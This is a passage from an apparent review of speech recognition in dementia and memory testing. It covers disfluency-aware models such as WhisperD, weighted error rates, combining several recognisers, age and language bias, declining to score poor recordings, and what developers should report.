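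In 2026, Wagner and colleagues built a successor that can produce either kind of transcript. After training the tokens that select the style, they fine-tuned Whisper's decoder on clips that each had a verbatim and a clean transcript. On English recordings with acted hesitations, this raised the F1 for all disfluencies from 53% with the tokens alone to 91%. In clean mode, its WER was 9.4%, compared with 14.2% for Whisper. One recogniser could therefore give a patient a readable message and a clinician a record of the hesitations. Broken-off words remain a weakness, with an F1 of 43% in English.

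*WhisperD* (Akinrintoyo, Abdelhalim and Salomons, 2025) applies similar training to the speech of people with dementia. It used 11.4 hours of speech, mostly picture descriptions and other tasks from DementiaBank, plus sessions in which five people with an average age of 83 talked to a robot. It tested the models on speakers kept out of training.

| Model | WER, before | WER, after | Fillers kept, before | Fillers kept, after |
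|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper small | 48% | 28% | 5% | 72% |
| Whisper medium | 39% | 24% | 4% | 70% |

This is a large gain from very little data. But Akinrintoyo and colleagues also found that WhisperD produced likely words where the speech was too unclear for human transcribers to write anything. Such guesses may be useful in a voice assistant, but in a memory test they could hide the failure the test is meant to detect.

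WhisperD was tested only on people with dementia, so the difference between its accuracy for them and for healthy speakers is unknown. Training a recogniser only on patients might even make it less accurate for healthy people, who already receive most of the additional false alarms in some dementia classifiers. Anyone who uses WhisperD in such a classifier and tests it on DementiaBank also needs to check that WhisperD wasn't trained on the test speakers.

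The way training transcripts label fillers also affects the error rate. When Lin and colleagues fine-tuned Whisper on English learners, spelling out each filler cut the WER from 6.2% to 5.5%, but marking each one with a "#" raised it to 7.2%. The scoring removed fillers from both the reference and the output, so correctly transcribed fillers can't explain the gain. Google's Gemini supplied the spellings from the recordings and existing transcripts, and labelling all 7,100 training and development samples cost $5. Labelling patients' speech this way would also be cheap, but it would mean sending their recordings to an outside company, and the recogniser would learn from any hesitations that Gemini added by mistake.

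Fine-tuning can also change words that were right before. Kim notes that it may alter word choice, punctuation and number formatting, and built the separate filler detector for Qwen3-ASR partly to avoid this. The detector adds fillers without changing the recognised words, which makes it easier to add to a tool that a clinic has already tested, but it doesn't recover broken-off words or repetitions.

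### Making some errors count more

After finding that deleted words did the most damage to their dementia classifier, Balagopalan and colleagues proposed training recognisers with a higher penalty for deletions. A simple version multiplies deletions by a weight, w:

weighted error rate = (S + w × D + I) / N

Suppose that for every 100 words spoken, one recogniser deletes 10 and inserts 2, while another deletes 4 and inserts 9, and neither makes substitutions. The first has the lower ordinary WER, 12% against 13%. If deletions count double (w = 2), the second has the lower weighted WER, 17% against 22%, but its transcripts contain nine words that nobody said for every 100 spoken.

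That trade could harm people who stutter, since Apple's researchers reduced errors on stuttered speech by penalising extra words. Balagopalan and colleagues also based their proposal on artificially generated errors and did not train a recogniser with the new penalty.

The best words to weight most heavily depend on the classifier. *Not All Errors Are Equal* (2024) examined a classifier based on BERT and found that words tied to the task, such as the objects in a picture, mattered a great deal but made up only 9% of the word errors. Common words such as "the" and "is" made up a large share of the errors but carried little information. Balagopalan and colleagues' classifier measured grammar, for which those common words are essential, so a penalty tuned for one classifier could make the other worse.

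### Combining several recognisers

If three recognisers each get 10% of words wrong and their errors are independent, at least two of them will be wrong on 2.8% of words, so a majority vote would remove most of the errors. The California Cognitive Assessment Battery, a set of computerised memory and thinking tests, uses a more elaborate vote. Software lines up the transcripts word by word, converts each recogniser's confidence score into an estimate of how often that recogniser is right at that score, and adds up the evidence for each candidate word.

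Woods, Blank and colleagues (2025), in *Advances in automated speech transcription during cognitive testing*, combined seven speech recognisers and tested them on 453 people with an average age of 60.5, who retold stories and described a picture. The individual recognisers had word error rates between 3.7% and 47.7%, and the combination had 2.1%. The average person said about 911 words, so the best single recogniser made about 34 errors per person and the combination about 19.

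It helped that participants wore noise-cancelling headsets and that the researchers gave every recogniser a list of words from the stories and the picture. The lead author works for Neurobehavioral Systems, the company that developed the combined recogniser. Woods and colleagues report that it reduced racial and gender bias, but they give no error rates by age. The participants' average age was 60.5, so it is unclear how well the recogniser works for people in their eighties.

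Voting can't correct errors that the recognisers share. Herron and colleagues' review found that different systems tend to do badly on the same groups of speakers, so voting may help those groups least. For example, if five of seven recognisers delete a hesitation such as "um", they could outvote the two that kept it.

The method also increases the privacy risk. According to *The California Cognitive Assessment Battery (CCAB)*, the system sends each recording to six cloud services. A patient who agrees to a memory test may not expect six companies to receive their voice, and a clinic has to check how each one stores it. Running several open models on the clinic's own computers would avoid this, but it would require more hardware and produce slower results.

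### Classifying from the sound

Classifiers that use only the sound avoid transcription errors, but Gulzar and colleagues found that they can still perform unequally by age and gender. Adding sound to a transcript doesn't guarantee equal performance either. *The Voice of Equity* tested two systems that combine sound and language on recordings from 2,058 people. For each age group, it calculated the share of healthy people, people with mild cognitive impairment and people with Alzheimer's disease whom the system labelled correctly, then averaged the three shares. This average was about 46% for people over 80 and 77% to 83% for younger groups.

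The most consistent remedy was to give some training examples more weight:

weight = expected number of people / actual number of people

The expected number is what the data would contain if diagnosis were unrelated to age. If the expected number of healthy people over 80 is 200 and the data contain only 100, each of them counts twice. This reweighting raised the figure for people over 80 to 59% in one system and 55% in the other without making results noticeably worse for other groups, but a gap of roughly 20 points or more remains. An earlier report on one of the systems, *National Institute on Aging PREPARE Challenge* (2025), had found no improvement from reweighting, so the benefit may depend on details of the training.

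Sound can also introduce biases unrelated to illness. In the data behind both reports, every Mandarin speaker had MCI, so a system could learn to treat the sound of Mandarin as a symptom. Weighting can't fix this, because there are no healthy Mandarin speakers to give more weight to. The speaking task also varied by language, with Spanish speakers only reading sentences aloud while others described pictures or told stories.

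### Refusing to score and asking a person

Some recordings are too poor to score automatically, and a tool that can detect them could withhold the score. The combined recogniser in California can help with this, because its confidence scores had a correlation of 0.75 with the actual accuracy of the transcripts, compared with 0.47 for the best single recogniser. Neither is good enough to catch every bad transcript.

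When a tool declines to score some recordings, the unfairness can shift from wrong results to missing ones. Suppose it declines to score 5% of people in their sixties and 30% of people in their eighties. Its results for the rest might be equally accurate at both ages, but the older people would be six times as likely to leave without a result. They miss the screening if the clinic sends them home, and they have already practised the test if the clinic asks them to repeat it. Declining to score therefore works only if a person can promptly score those recordings instead. Developers can look for the problem in advance by comparing confidence levels between groups, as *Evaluating Web-Based Automatic Transcription for Alzheimer Speech Data* set out to do for patients and healthy volunteers.

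Human correction is the most dependable way to fix a single patient's transcript, because a listener can hear a quiet word or a stutter that the recogniser missed. But Wormald and Harrington needed several rounds of review by multiple analysts to get reliable transcripts of thirteen five-minute recordings, and a clinic couldn't do that for every patient. Correcting an existing draft is quicker than transcribing from scratch, but the draft can lead the listener to overlook what it leaves out.

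Staff could concentrate on the words that decide the score. On a word-recall test, a clinician might listen only to the gaps and the low-confidence words, which would take a few minutes. Staff can't narrow the check this way for a classifier that uses grammar and hesitations. The 2026 system by Wagner and colleagues may help, because it can take a clean transcript and add the hesitations from the recording. In a test on meetings, it preserved 96% of rare words when it had the clean transcript and only 7% without it. Someone would still have to check the hesitations it added, and all of these checks require the clinic to keep the audio.

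### What developers should report

A developer should report errors by speaker, because the tool will be used on new people and not just new recordings. Patel and colleagues recommend giving the median and standard deviation along with results for each group and type of speech. Nguyen and colleagues found that many apparent improvements on a panel of 41 people were smaller than the uncertainty due to differences between speakers, and rarely recurred with other people. Some changes that made no difference on average made results worse for slow or severely affected speakers. Their best entry trained without the panel's speakers had an error rate about 1.3 times as high on the official hidden test as on the panel, so reporting results only from the recordings used to choose between versions would have understated its errors.

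Age bands should be narrow enough to separate people in their sixties from people in their eighties, which a single "over 60" band doesn't do. People in each band should do the same task as a younger comparison group. The report should also give the number of people in each band, their health and accents where known, and how many of the test sentences were in the training data.

A single overall WER is not enough to measure how well a recogniser transcribes disfluencies. The 2025 Speech Accessibility Project challenge scored each utterance against a verbatim and a clean reference and kept the better result. This is fair to recognisers with different transcription styles, but it doesn't penalise one that deletes every hesitation. Developers of clinical tools should state which reference they used and report separate figures for fillers, repetitions, revisions and broken-off words, counting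 both the disfluencies that the recogniser missed and those it wrongly added.

Gordon and Wais note that earlier studies of verbal memory tests compared automatic and human transcripts without measuring how the errors affected scores adjusted for age and other characteristics. For a memory test, the developer should report how many people in each group change classification when a human corrects the transcript. For a dementia classifier, the developer should report sensitivity and specificity by age band, accent and speech disorder, separately for human and automatic transcripts. The same table should include the share of people the tool refuses to score. Nguyen and colleagues set their pass marks before looking at the results, and a clinic could ask a supplier to do the same each time the supplier replaces the recogniser.
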